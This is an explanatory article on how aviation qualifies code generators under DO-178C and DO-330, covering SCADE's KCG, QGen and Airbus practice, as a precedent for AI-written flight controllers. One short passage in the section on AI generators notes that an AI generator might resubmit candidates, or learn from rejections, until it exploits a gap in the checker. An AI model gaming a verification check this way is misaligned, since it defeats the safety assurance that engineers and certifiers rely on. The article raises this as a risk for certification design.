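# Qualified code generators in avionics as a precedent for trusting AI-generated controllers

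## How aviation decides whether to trust a software tool

A flight controller is software that reads the pilot's commands and the aircraft's sensors at a fixed rate and each time computes commands for the actuators, which move the elevators, ailerons and rudder. Programs called code generators now write much of this software. Engineers draw the controller as a block diagram, and the generator turns the diagram into source code. A fault in the generator can reach the aircraft through any controller it produces. Aviation authorities therefore have rules for when a manufacturer may rely on such a tool and what evidence the manufacturer must provide. AI systems have begun to write controllers too, which makes those rules a natural precedent to examine.

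### From control law to object code

A controller implements a control law, the mathematical rule that turns measurements and commands into actuator commands. Real control laws run to many pages of diagrams, but a single filter is enough to follow the process from end to end:

y[k] = y[k−1] + 0.1 (u[k] − y[k−1])

Here u[k] is the angle the pilot commands in cycle k and y[k] is the filtered angle. In each cycle the filter closes a tenth of the gap between its previous value and the command, so a sudden movement of the stick becomes a gradual movement of the surface. A limiter then holds the output to at most 15 degrees in either direction, but the filter still uses the unlimited y in the next cycle.

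Suppose y starts at zero and the command jumps to 20 degrees. The first cycle gives 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 degrees, the second gives 2 + 0.1 × 18 = 3.8, and the third gives 3.8 + 0.1 × 16.2 = 5.42. Since the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each cycle, y[k] = 20(1 − 0.9^k). This gives 14.92 degrees at cycle 13 and 15.42 at cycle 14, so the output reaches its 15-degree limit at cycle 14 and stays there while y continues to approach 20.

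This formula is rewritten several times before it reaches the aircraft. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023), a handbook from the company that sells the SCADE modelling tools, describes the usual steps. System engineers decide what the aircraft function must do and which part of it software will handle. From that, the software team writes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, how fast it must run, how much memory it may use and how it must respond to failures. For the filter, a high-level requirement might read: "The output shall follow the command with a smooth lag and shall not exceed 15 degrees in either direction."

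The team then refines these into low-level requirements, detailed enough to write code from, and a software architecture. In a model-based project the low-level requirements take the form of a design model, a formal block diagram or state machine. The filter's design model has a subtraction, a gain of 0.1, an addition, a unit delay that supplies the previous y (with zero as its initial value) and a limiter. Source code comes next, from a programmer or a code generator:

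```c
y = y + 0.1f * (u - y);
if (y > 15.0f)        out = 15.0f;
else if (y < -15.0f)  out = -15.0f;
else                  out = y;
```

A compiler and a linker finally turn the source code into object code, the binary instructions that the flight computer executes.

Each time people rewrite the software in a new form, they settle details that the previous form left open. For example, the high-level requirement about 15 degrees doesn't specify whether the limit applies only to the output or also to the remembered y. The two versions behave identically throughout the 20-degree step but differ when the command returns to zero after a long hold. If only the output is limited, the surface stays at 15 degrees for two more cycles and drops to 14.58 in the third. If the remembered value is limited too, the surface drops to 13.5 degrees immediately. Both versions pass if the code is compared only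 with the requirement. According to Ansys, many of the activities in the aviation standard exist to catch errors that people introduce when they transform software from one written form into another.

### What the standard requires of the software

That standard is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the American body RTCA published in December 2011 and its European partner EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one means of showing compliance with the airworthiness rules and allows for others. A company that chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. The European regulator's counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12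 and RTCA DO-178*, matches the American text as far as practicable. DO-178C sets objectives, lists activities that can meet them, and describes the evidence that shows they have been met. It prescribes no design method, programming language or tool.

Most of the objectives concern verification, which means comparing each product of development with what it was derived from: high-level requirements with system requirements, the design model with the high-level requirements, source code with the design model, and object code with the requirements. The standard prefers the word "verification" to "testing" because testing "in general, cannot show the absence of errors", as quoted in *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, a set of slides by Lawford, a software-certification researcher at McMaster University. Verification therefore includes reviews and analyses as well as testing.

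Validation means checking whether the requirements themselves are right. DO-178C mostly leaves this to the engineers who design the aircraft's systems, who follow a separate guideline, ARP4754A, and its recent successor, ARP4754B. In the wording that Ansys reproduces, validation of system requirements "is not usually part of the software life cycle processes". Suppose that at high speed the filter's control surface can safely take only 12 degrees, but the requirement sets the limit at 15. The design model and the code also use 15, and every test confirms that the output stops there. Verification succeeds at each step because each step is checked only against the one before it. Only comparing the top-level requirement with the physical aircraft can expose the mistake. A code generator starts from the design model, so even a well-made one cannot catch it.

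How much verification a piece of software needs depends on what happens if it fails. The system safety assessment sorts failures into five classes, and each class corresponds to a software level. The examples below come from Ansys and the totals from Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools.

| Level | Failure condition | Example | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 71 |
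| B | Hazardous | Injuries to several people | 69 |
| C | Major | Flight management system down; the pilot does its work by hand | 62 |
| D | Minor | Some communication with the ground done by hand | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | Cabin entertainment down | 0 |

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but they also differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code and in which objectives require independence. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines independence as verification by someone who did not produce the item being verified, so the person who wrote the filter's code cannot sign off its review.

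Level A tests must also come from the requirements, not from the code. A tester who reads the code first will tend to record what it does as the expected result. For the filter, the expected values 2, 3.8 and 5.42 come from the formula in the design model, and the tester compares the program's output with them.

After running these tests, the team measures which parts of the code they exercised. Level C requires that the tests execute every statement, and Level B also requires that every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), meaning the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, the decision "A or (B and C)" is false when A and B are false and C is true. Changing only A to true makes the outcome true, and so does changing only B. With A false and B and C true, changing C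 to false makes the outcome false again. These four tests satisfy MC/DC, while testing every combination would take eight.

The filter's decisions have one condition each, so MC/DC reduces to making each of them true and false, and even that catches something. A test of the 20-degree step that stops after ten cycles reaches 13.03 degrees and never triggers the limiter. Fourteen cycles trigger the upper limit, and the lower one still needs a negative command. A gap of this kind can mean a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that no requirement calls for. In the last case the code is an error, and the team should remove it even if it appears harmless. (Code that the team has deliberately deactivated may stay, provided that the team shows nothing can switch it on by accident.)

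All of this depends on traceability, a record that links system requirements to high-level requirements, high-level requirements to low-level requirements, and low-level requirements to source code. It also links requirements to tests. Without this record, nobody could identify code that no requirement calls for or requirements that have not been implemented.

Several companion documents adapt the scheme to particular techniques. DO-330 sets out how to qualify a software tool. DO-331 covers development from models. Every model must have a complete set of requirements above and outside it, so that a design model can never be its own specification. DO-333 covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software. A company can now earn credit for these methods without justifying them as an alternative method (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017, *Formal Methods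 Tool Qualification*).

Manufacturers want their tools to earn certification credit, which is an authority's acceptance that a process or a tool's result satisfies a certification requirement. Ansys, which has a commercial interest in the figure, estimates that verification takes up to 80 percent of the development budget for high-integrity software. Nobody in the field disputes that verification is expensive, so a tool that lets a team skip part of it is very valuable. The risk is that the team may skip the checks that would have caught an error made by the tool.

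### When a tool needs qualification

Under Section 12.2 of DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output in the way the standard's verification chapter describes. A certification authority accepts qualification as evidence that the tool's output can be relied on without being checked.

A tool needs qualification only if both parts of the condition hold. If a team generates the filter's code and then reviews and tests it exactly as if a colleague had written it, the generator needs no qualification, because its errors face the same scrutiny as a human's. If the team wants to skip the review because the generator is reliable, the same generator needs qualification. Because the need depends on how the tool is used, authorities grant qualification only within a particular project. A company that has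 qualified a generator for one aircraft must present the case again for the next, although it can reuse much of the evidence.

Three criteria then sort the tools by the harm a fault in them could do.

Criterion 1 covers tools, such as code generators, whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that a fault in the tool could insert an error. A code generator's dangerous faults are those that make the code disagree with the model and that no later step detects. Other faults are less serious. Pothon (2015) points out in *Dissimilar tools* that a generator that crashes, or that produces code the compiler rejects, yields no software at all.

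Criterion 3, the mildest, covers a tool that could fail to detect an error, such as a program that checks source code against a coding standard. A fault in such a tool causes harm only if the code also contains an error the tool should have caught.

Criterion 2 covers the same sort of tool when the team uses its result to justify dropping some other activity. Ansys gives the example of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Criterion 3 applies if the analyser only replaces part of the manual code review, but criterion 2 applies if the team also leaves out run-time protection against numerical overflow because the analyser found no overflows. In Lawford's example, a team proves that the code conforms to the low-level requirements and then omits the unit tests. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, a guide to the tool standard, explains that this use deserves stricter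 treatment because DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, and the team is removing one of them.

The criterion and the software level together fix the tool qualification level, or TQL, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: could miss an error, and the team drops other work because of it | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
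| 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

These are the assignments in the FAA circular. (The Ansys handbook prints TQL-3 for criterion 1 at Level D, which appears to be a misprint.)

The levels differ greatly in the work they require. Lawford, drawing on figures from Nick Tudor of the verification company D-RisQ, counts 14 objectives at TQL-5 and 24 more at TQL-4. At TQL-5 the user of a tool can meet every objective without seeing how the vendor built it. The user states what the tool must do, tests that it does so where it will run, and keeps the records. From TQL-4 upwards the authority also wants evidence about how the tool was developed, beginning with requirements that describe every function it has. According to Pothon, TQL-1 takes an effort similar to that for the airborne software itself.

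DO-178C leaves validation to the system engineers, but DO-330 requires the user of a tool to validate it. The user must assess whether the tool's stated operational requirements are complete and relevant to the credit claimed, then run the tool to confirm that it meets the project's needs. Someone must therefore be able to write down in advance what the tool should do with every input it may receive. For a code generator, this is a long list of translation rules of the form "for this block, produce this code".

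### Qualifying the generator or checking its output

A team using a code generator at Level A can therefore satisfy section 12.2 in two ways. It can qualify the generator at TQL-1, as was done for KCG, SCADE's code generator, or leave the generator unqualified and verify all of its output, by hand or with another tool. If that tool only checks the source code, and the team claims no credit beyond that check, the tool falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. Pothon tabulates these alternatives for each software level, and such a tool needs TQL-5 at every level from A to D.

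Qualifying a generator earns more certification credit than checking its output, though checking seems far cheaper on those figures. A qualified generator can satisfy nearly all the objectives for reviewing source code: that the code complies with the low-level requirements and the architecture, conforms to the coding standard, is verifiable, traces back to the model, and is accurate and consistent. The exceptions are worst-case execution time and stack usage, which the team can analyse only once the code exists. The team must also confirm that the generator processed the complete set of input files. DO-330 describes how tests on a representative set of models, run once during qualification, can replace low-level tests that the team would otherwise repeat for every version of the software. With an unqualified generator, according to Pothon, the credit covers only the source code and provides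 none of this relief in testing.

In *Streamlining Software Development with Certifiable Code Generation*, Taft describes the practical effect of qualification from the perspective of AdaCore, a company that has been qualifying its own code generator. Code from an unqualified generator must go through the same verification as hand-written code. If the generator is qualified at TQL-1, the team can concentrate on the model and the finished application. Taft concedes that projects tend to stay on an old version of a tool because requalifying a newer one may mean starting over.

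A checker's low qualification level, TQL-5, determines how much evidence the authority wants about it, but doesn't mean the checker is easy to specify. Pothon argues that the requirements for a complete checker may be more complex than those for the generator, since the checker has to recognise every error that an unqualified generator might make, including code that nobody asked for. He says the approach has worked for simple outputs such as configuration files, but that code from a functional design model generally needs several tools together with manual review. This is one experienced consultant's view, and an industry forum on aeronautical software had considered a paper on the subject but dropped it for lack of consensus.

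Under DO-330's guidance, a tool that checks another must not share a cause of error with it, such as a common library, and the unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the qualified one. Separate development teams help, as does a different technical approach, as when one checks the solution of an equation by substituting it back. Wagner and colleagues studied this arrangement for model checkers, which search a system's possible states for violations of a property and are large and hard to qualify. If a model checker also writes out a certificate of its proof, a small independent program can check the certificate, and they investigated whether an applicant could qualify that program instead of the model checker.

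Whichever way the team chooses, it establishes only that the code matches the model given to the generator. Pothon describes the purpose of qualifying a code generator as "What is in the model is in the code", and adds that a code generator should not be used to verify the model. If the filter's design model has the wrong limit, a generator that works correctly will put that wrong limit in the code.

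### The question about AI generators

An AI generator is an AI system, usually a language model, that writes a controller, its design model or its code. Section 12.2 applies to it as written. If its output goes into Level A software and nobody verifies it, the generator is a criterion 1 tool and needs TQL-1. If people or qualified tools verify the output as the standard describes, the generator needs no qualification, even if nobody understands how it works.

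Aviation can trust a code generator by qualifying it, by proving it correct, or by leaving it untrusted and verifying each output. Which of these can also justify flying a controller that an AI system wrote depends largely on how complete the specification is. A conventional generator starts from a design model that already specifies where the filter's limit applies. An AI generator that starts from the sentence about 15 degrees has to choose where the limit applies, and a checker working from the same sentence will accept either choice.

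Trust also depends on how well the checker handles an AI generator. The precautions in DO-330 guard against two tools making the same mistake by accident or interfering with each other. An AI generator may submit one candidate after another until the checker accepts one, or may have learned from earlier rejections what the checker accepts. If the checker has a gap, an AI generator working in either way is far more likely to find it than a conventional code generator with an occasional fault.

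## SCADE's qualified code generator

If a code generator is unqualified, engineers must review the source code it generates on every project, and again whenever a change to the design model yields new code. Qualification at TQL-1 is mostly a one-time effort. The vendor qualifies the tool, and its users then skip the source-code review and spend their time on the model. Ansys uses this argument to sell KCG, the code generator of the SCADE Suite.

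If qualifying the generator takes effort Q, verifying the generated source code for one release of the flight software takes v, and claiming credit for the qualified tool on that release takes c, then qualification breaks even after Q / (v − c) releases. With invented figures of 200 person-months for Q, 10 for v and 2 for c, that is 25 releases. A company with one aircraft and five releases would spend more effort on qualification than it saved. For a vendor whose customers make a hundred releases between them, the qualification effort comes to 2 person-months per release.

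KCG's makers have spread its cost over many aeronautics programmes. *The SCADE Certification Kits* (Dion, 2013) counts 53 under DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard. Thirty were certified and 23 were still working towards certification. They included more than 98 systems, most of them at Level A. Dion was chief technology officer of Esterel Technologies, the French company that developed SCADE and by then a subsidiary of Ansys. He also claimed that certification credit for the generator drastically reduces low-level testing, but his slides contain no measurements. Both this and the savings that Ansys advertises remain vendor claims.

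However, a vendor pays for qualification only once per version. According to Electronic Specifier's *Esterel Technologies Expands Certification Coverage with SCADE*, a company announcement, authorities had accepted earlier versions of KCG for more than 25 aircraft programmes. KCG 6.0 still needed its own first qualification, planned for spring 2008 on several aircraft, including the Airbus A400M transport. Ansys' 2023 handbook still describes a version 6 release, KCG 6.6.2, which belongs to the 2021 R2 edition of SCADE Suite.

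### The Scade language

SCADE is the product family, and Scade is the language in which engineers write its models. Scade grew out of Lustre, a language for control software invented by Caspi and Halbwachs. Researchers later built a verified compiler for Lustre, called Vélus. Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet (2017), in *Scade 6*, write that people at first mostly saw SCADE as a graphical notation for Lustre, with a qualified code generator as its one key addition. Version 6 greatly extended the language (Pouzet, 2019, *Scade 6, a Formal Language for Embedded Software Development*).

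A Scade program runs in cycles. At the start of each cycle, the surrounding software samples the inputs. The program then computes its outputs, and the surrounding software sends them to the actuators. The surrounding software must keep the inputs constant during the computation, for example by copying a sensor driver's buffer before the cycle starts, because an input that changed partway through would give the program two different values for the same instant.

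Within this scheme a variable stands for a flow, a sequence with one value per cycle, and an equation defines a flow for every cycle at once. The operator `pre` gives a flow's value in the previous cycle. Since the first cycle has no predecessor, the operator `->` supplies a starting value: `a -> b` equals a in the first cycle and b in all later ones. The filter with its limiter then looks like this:

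```
node Filter(u: float32) returns (out: float32)
var py, y: float32;
let
  py  = 0.0 -> pre y;
  y   = py + 0.1 * (u - py);
  out = if y > 15.0 then 15.0
        else if y < -15.0 then -15.0 else y;
tel
```

With a constant command of 20 degrees, py is 0 and y is 2 in the first cycle, and py is 2 and y is 3.8 in the second. The three equations can be written in any order because each is a definition, not an instruction. Most engineers would draw them as a diagram, with a wire for each flow and a box for each operator.

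Small changes in a model can still change its output. If the engineer drops py and writes `y = 0.0 -> pre y + 0.1 * (u - pre y)`, the arrow applies to the whole right-hand side, so y is 0 in the first cycle and 2 only in the second. The output then reaches its limit at cycle 15 instead of 14. Both models are legal and have an exact meaning, and KCG will translate either one faithfully.

Flows suit filters and control laws, and Scade also has state machines for behaviour that depends on modes. Ansys' example is a roll controller with an Off state and an On state, where On contains a smaller machine that moves from Nominal to Failsoft if the aircraft rolls too fast. When the pilot switches the controller off, the program leaves both On and the smaller machine, whichever state that machine was in. If two transitions could fire in the same cycle, the model specifies which one takes priority.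 Scade bans some constructs that other state-machine notations allow, such as a transition that crosses the border of an enclosing state, because their meaning is hard to define precisely.

### The checks before code generation

KCG generates code only after a model has passed four kinds of checks. The KCG Semantics Checker, a separate tool, lets users run the same checks while they are still drawing the model.

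Type checking makes sure that a wire carries the kind of value its destination expects. Connecting a Boolean "autopilot engaged" signal to u would fail this check.

Initialization checking looks for flows that have no value in the first cycle. If the filter's first equation were just `py = pre y`, py would be undefined at power-up. In hand-written C, the corresponding mistake can leave the filter's starting angle set to whatever was in memory.

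Causality checking looks for flows that depend on themselves within one cycle. The C statement in the previous section, `y = y + 0.1f * (u - y)`, is correct because the y on the right is the old value. The same text is circular as a Scade equation. Read as algebra, it would force y to equal u, so the input would not be filtered at all. Causality errors can also run through several operators. For example, a speed controller's throttle command might depend on a target speed that itself depends on the throttle command. The engineer breaks the loop by inserting a delay, so that the target speed uses the previous cycle's throttle command.

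Clock checking deals with parts of a model that run at different rates. Suppose the filter runs only every fourth cycle, while another operator adds the filter's output to a signal that has a value in every cycle. In the other three cycles, the filter has no output to add. The check fails until the engineer specifies what value to use in those cycles.

All four checks test whether the model has a definite meaning. They do not test whether 0.1 is the right gain or 15 degrees the right limit, and they do not rule out arithmetic overflow, which the team has to analyse separately.

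### From the equations to C

Ansys' description of KCG and its example code show how the translation works. KCG first runs the checks described above and stops if it finds an error. It then turns equations that hold simultaneously into instructions that run one after another, ordering them by dependency so that py is computed before y, and y before out. If an engineer later adds an operator in the middle, KCG works out the new order, which programmers otherwise do by hand and sometimes get wrong.

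The program also has to store certain values from one cycle to the next, in a data structure called the context. Here it needs to store only y, because py uses it in the following cycle. Values used only within a cycle can be local variables.

KCG either turns each operator in the model into a C function or copies its code into the place where it is used, depending on options that the engineers set. These options affect speed and memory use, but according to Ansys they never alter what the model does. State machines become `switch` statements. For the roll controller, one switch tests the transition conditions and selects the state for this cycle, and a second computes that state's outputs and stores the state for the next cycle.

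The C below is a hand-written illustration in the style of the examples that Ansys prints, not actual output of KCG:

```c
void Filter_reset(outC_Filter *outC)
{
  outC->y = 0.0f;
}

void Filter(inC_Filter *inC, outC_Filter *outC)
{
  kcg_float32 py;

  py = outC->y;
  outC->y = py + (0.1f * (inC->u - py));
  if (outC->y > 15.0f) {
    outC->out = 15.0f;
  }
  else if (outC->y < -15.0f) {
    outC->out = -15.0f;
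  }
  else {
    outC->out = outC->y;
  }
}
```

The surrounding software calls `Filter_reset` once at start-up, which implements the `0.0 ->` in the model, and then calls `Filter` every cycle. KCG keeps the model's names in the code, adds comments that point back to the diagram, and writes a file that maps model elements to code. It also writes a log, which the team must check for errors.

KCG generates code in a small subset of C. The code has no recursion, and every loop has a bound fixed at code generation, so an analyser can compute the worst-case execution time and maximum stack use. All other memory is allocated statically, so the program can't run out of it in flight.

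The code does no arithmetic on addresses and never passes a function as an argument, so a reader or an analysis tool can tell from each line which variables it reads or writes and which functions it calls. The code also has no jumps such as `goto`, so it runs in the order its structure suggests.

Other restrictions guard against differences between compilers. C leaves the order of evaluation inside many expressions to the compiler, so an expression that both changes and reads a variable can give different results under two compilers. KCG generates no such expressions. It also writes all parentheses and type conversions explicitly, so readers don't have to remember C's rules for them. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Space Software* adds that the code complies with MISRA C, a widely used set of rules for C in critical systems.

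Control software rarely needs the features these restrictions forbid, but hardware drivers and interrupt handlers often do. Ansys recommends writing those by hand, and estimates that SCADE suits 60 to 90 percent of the software in an embedded system. KCG's qualification provides no certification credit for the rest.

### What TQL-1 asks of the vendor

The certification authority wants to see evidence of how the vendor built KCG and verified that it works. Ansys packages much of this evidence as a certification kit, which the user presents to the authority as part of a project.

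The tool operational requirements describe what KCG does, how to use it, and the coding rules its output follows. A separate manual defines the Scade language. It defines the four checks formally, but the behaviour of a correct model only semi-formally, in a mixture of text and mathematics. Tests of KCG compare the generated code's behaviour with the behaviour the manual prescribes for the model.

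A tool qualification plan covers the project's organization and the stages of development. It also lists the tools used to build KCG, some of which are themselves qualified, and gives the certification credit that users will seek. Ansys says that authorities have audited the documents in the kit on several past projects. The company keeps KCG's design, source code and tests on its premises rather than in the kit, and lets authorities audit them there.

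DO-330's objectives closely follow those for airborne software, including the ones for test coverage. At TQL-1, tests must achieve MC/DC on the generator's source code, as they must on the code of Level A software.

Meeting these objectives was an unusual problem for Esterel Technologies because of the language it chose. According to *Experience Report* (Pagano et al., 2009), the company decided in 2006 to base the new generator on Objective Caml (OCaml), a functional programming language from the research world. OCaml suits compilers because a compiler consists largely of rules of the form "if the model has this shape, produce that code". OCaml's pattern matching expresses such rules directly and warns the programmer about any shape that no rule handles. But the standards had grown up around languages like C and Ada, so the company had to show that a program written in a different style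 met their demanding rules. OCaml also relies on a runtime system that allocates and reclaims memory automatically. The code KCG generates must never manage memory this way, but authorities can accept it in KCG itself because the generator runs on an engineer's workstation, where running out of memory would only make a build fail.

Two further documents specify which version of KCG the evidence covers and what software environment it assumes. A team that installs a different version can't rely on that evidence.

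The accomplishment summary lists known defects, limitations and conditions of use. Dion also described a Safety Status Report, which the company regularly sent to all users with the status of the defects remaining in KCG since the summary came out. A qualified generator can therefore have bugs that its users know about and whose risk they must manage, for instance by avoiding a construct that triggers one. Ansys says that the equivalence of the generated code to the model "can be formally guaranteed", but the evidence in the kit consists of careful development, extensive tests and an open list of faults, without a machine-checked proof.

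### What KCG discharges and what remains

Ansys works through the objectives in DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, and assigns a means of meeting each one.

| What the team must show | Objectives | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The high-level requirements are right and comply with the system requirements | 7 | People review them, as on any project |
| The design model complies with the high-level requirements, is consistent, suits the computer, and so on | 13, plus 3 if the team claims credit for simulation | People review and simulate the model; the semantic checks help with consistency |
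| The source code complies with the model and the architecture, is verifiable and traceable, and conforms to standards | 5 | KCG's qualification |
| The source code is accurate and consistent | 1 | KCG's qualification for the translation; the team for execution time, stack use and overflow |
| Compiling and linking went correctly, and any separate parameter data are correct and verified | 3 | The team, by the usual means |
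| The object code complies with the requirements, withstands abnormal inputs and suits the computer | 5 | Tests on the target computer |
| The tests are correct and cover the requirements and the code | 9 | Reviews, plus model coverage and a sample of C code |

KCG thus fully meets five objectives and most of a sixth, provided the team confirms that the log is free of errors. Someone must also review the interface wherever the model calls a hand-written C function.

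Most of the remaining work is reviewing the design model. A person still has to check that the filter has a suitable lag and that the limiter is placed as required. Reviewers can read a printed report of the model instead of the model itself. The tool that produces the report is qualified to TQL-5 because reviewers who rely on the report would miss any operator it left out.

Simulation supplements the review. The team writes test cases from the high-level requirements and runs them on the model on an ordinary computer. The simulator has TQL-5 qualification as well, but people must review the cases, procedures and results. The team then reruns the same cases on the target computer to test the object code. Because these tests also exercise the low-level requirements, the team needs few separate low-level tests, mainly for library operators. The reduction in testing that Dion claimed comes from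 this reuse.

The team also remains responsible for the algorithm's numerical behaviour. In 32-bit arithmetic the filter never quite reaches 20 degrees, because once the gap shrinks to about a hundred-thousandth of a degree, the increment is too small to change y. This is harmless here, but a similar effect can matter in an integrator that runs for hours, and a faithful translation will preserve it.

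SCADE also has a prover, Design Verifier, which can search all possible behaviours of a model for violations of a given property. In Ansys' example, a landing-gear controller must never command retraction while the aircraft is landing or on the ground. Ansys has not qualified Design Verifier, so a team can use it to find errors early but not to replace any other verification. The prover also depends on someone choosing the right property.

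### Model coverage in place of code coverage

Level A requires MC/DC coverage of the source code. SCADE measures coverage on the model instead, because measuring the tests against the source code would be awkward if the team no longer examines it.

The coverage tool attaches tags to points in the model, such as a wire or the branch of an `if`. As a test runs, the tags travel with the data, and a point counts as covered when its tag reaches an output. For example, a ten-cycle test of the 20-degree command doesn't cover the constant 15.0 in the filter's limiter, because the test ends before the limiter acts. A fourteen-cycle test runs long enough for the constant's tag to reach the output.

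The tool offers three criteria, one for each level of code coverage. The weakest, "Influence", requires only that every point has affected an output, and corresponds to statement coverage. The next also requires that each Boolean wire has affected an output both when true and when false, which corresponds to decision coverage. The strictest, which corresponds to MC/DC, takes masking into account. In the decision "A or (B and C)", a test with all three true does not show that B matters, since A alone makes the result true. The two weaker criteria still let B's tag pass, but the strictest blocks it.

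Ansys claims that if the tests cover the whole model by one of these criteria, they also cover all of KCG's generated code by the matching one. DO-331 allows a team to use model coverage for the code objectives only if this correspondence holds. The team must measure coverage with the same options that it uses to generate the flight code. Some model constructs lead KCG to generate code that no test can reach. The tool warns about these exceptions, and the team must deal with them.

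The coverage tool falls under criterion 2 and needs TQL-4 because its result justifies dropping another activity, code coverage analysis. The simulator only checks whether tests pass, so it needs TQL-5.

Besides satisfying the code objectives, the measurement can expose gaps in the requirements. Ansys describes a case in which the tests never reset an integrator. The reset was correct behaviour, but the high-level requirements omitted the rule that changing the speed mode resets all filters, so the team added it. If the reset had been unintended, the team would have had to remove it from the model.

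Gaps in coverage point to parts of the model that no requirement calls for, but they don't reveal a questionable choice in a required part. For example, a long step to 20 degrees and another to −20 would fully cover the filter whether it limits only the output or the remembered value too, and the requirement about 15 degrees allows either.

### The C compiler

KCG's qualification ends at the C source code. The flight computer runs object code, which an unqualified C compiler produces. The usual safeguard under DO-178C is to test the object code on the target computer, and the SCADE tests do that. At Level A, the team must also look for object code the compiler added that does not trace to the source.

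To address this gap, Ansys supplies a test suite called the Compiler Verification Kit (CVK). Its developers used KCG's requirements to list every elementary C construct that KCG can generate. They then studied the limits that C standards and compiler manuals give for features such as the nesting of expressions and control structures and the number of arguments in a function call. They used this information to build Scade models from which KCG generates C containing all the elementary constructs and many combinations of them.

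The user compiles this sample with the project's own compiler, runs it on the target computer, and compares the results with the expected ones. The tests reach full MC/DC coverage of the sample. The user can also inspect the sample's object code for instructions that don't trace back to the source, and use the findings as evidence for similar code in the project's software.

Arguing from a sample makes sense only because KCG's output is regular. KCG builds its code from a fixed set of patterns, whereas a human programmer can combine C's features freely. A compiler that handles each pattern correctly will therefore probably handle the whole program correctly. The user must check that the flight software stays within the complexity that the sample covers. If its expressions or data structures nest more deeply than the sample's, the user has to extend the sample or split up the model.

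Even so, a compiler fault that appears only with a combination absent from the sample could go undetected. Ansys says that CVK does not validate the compiler in general and that users should get that evidence from the compiler's supplier. CVK shows that the compiler correctly translated many programs like the team's own, but only the tests on the target computer provide evidence about the compiled flight program itself.

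### QGen and the Thales generator

Another qualified generator, AdaCore's QGen, starts from models in Simulink and Stateflow, which many control engineers already use. It generates either C that follows the MISRA rules or SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for formal verification. Unlike Scade, Simulink was not designed for qualification, so the vendor first has to define a safe subset of it. Taft reports AdaCore research in which six out of ten companies in the high-integrity industry either translated models into code by hand or had to rework the output of a commercial generator with other tools.

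AdaCore sells a company-wide licence to keep projects from getting stuck on an old qualified version. All of a customer's projects share one set of qualification evidence, and an annual update can move them to a newer version of Simulink, add a second output language or satisfy another certification authority. In effect, the customer pays for requalification by subscription, because the cost recurs whenever the tool or its input language changes.

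Taft's undated paper leaves it unclear whether AdaCore has finished qualifying QGen at TQL-1. He writes that qualification is in progress, but also that Collins Aerospace uses "the TQL-1 release" for its Perigon flight computer. He credits QGen with saving Collins thousands of hours of testing, verification and certification effort, which is again a vendor's claim. A second customer, part of the Mitsubishi group, chose the tool for a research project at Level C, where a generator would need only TQL-3.

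Thales built a code generator for its own use. Aviation Today reported in 2017 that the tool, written in Ada, reads an XML description and produces source code for a Level B avionics system. Thales qualified it at TQL-2, the level required for such software, and verified it with a qualified coverage analyser and an automated check of coding rules. A generator for one company's avionics needs to accept only the inputs that the company's engineers write, which keeps the list of translation rules short. But Thales can spread the cost over only its own projects, and to use the tool for Level A code, it would need to either gather more evidence about the generator or fully verify the generated code.

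## How Airbus generates flight-control code

Airbus, like Thales, built a code generator for its own use, but Airbus qualified its tool for Level A flight controls. The Airbus generator does less than KCG. Programmers write a piece of C by hand for each kind of block, and the generator only sets the order in which the pieces run. Airbus can therefore rely on qualification for that small step and check the compiler's output by other means.

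### From SAO to SCADE

The practice began with the A320, an airliner certified in early 1988 whose computers drive every control surface electrically. Programmers had to interpret the control engineers' specifications for those computers exactly as the engineers intended. Aerospatiale, the French company that designed the system and later became part of Airbus, created a graphical notation called SAO (*Spécification Assistée par Ordinateur*, computer-assisted specification) for this purpose. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, explain that every SAO symbol has a formal definition and that strict rules govern how symbols may connect. For most of the A320's flight-control software, the software specification was a copy of the SAO sheets, which removed a translation step where people could make mistakes.

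SAO sheets are precise enough for a program to generate code from them. The early Airbus tool took the software package for each symbol on a sheet from a library and linked the packages together. Certification authorities treated automatic code generation as one of the new issues they had to address for these aircraft.

SCADE later replaced SAO. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris describe it as a derivative of SAO in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*. *Efficient Development of Airborne Software with SCADE Suite* (Camus and Dion, 2003), a paper from the vendor Esterel Technologies, reports that Airbus helped define SCADE and attached SCADE models to its contracts with equipment makers. According to these accounts, the primary computers run the elaborate control laws, and the secondary computers run simpler ones and take over if the primaries fail.

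| Aircraft | Origin of the flight-control code |
|---|---|
| A320 | First use of automatic coding; extent not stated |
| A340, early versions | Primary computers partly generated; secondary computers coded by hand |
| A340-500 | 70 percent of the secondary computers' code generated, with KCG |
| A340-600 | A significant part of both generated |
| A380 | Different automatic coding tools for primary and secondary computers |

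Airbus has thus used both KCG and its own generator, and drawing a controller in SCADE does not settle which tool produces the code.

In *La certification, ou comment faire confiance au logiciel pour l'avionique critique* (2008), Ladier, then head of software methods and quality for avionics at Airbus France, counted lines of source code for ten avionics computers, labelled only C1 to C10. Generators had produced 6.23 million lines, or 85 percent of the total, and programmers had written the other 1.10 million by hand. Three of the computers had no generated code, while in another, generated lines outnumbered handwritten ones by 29 to 1.

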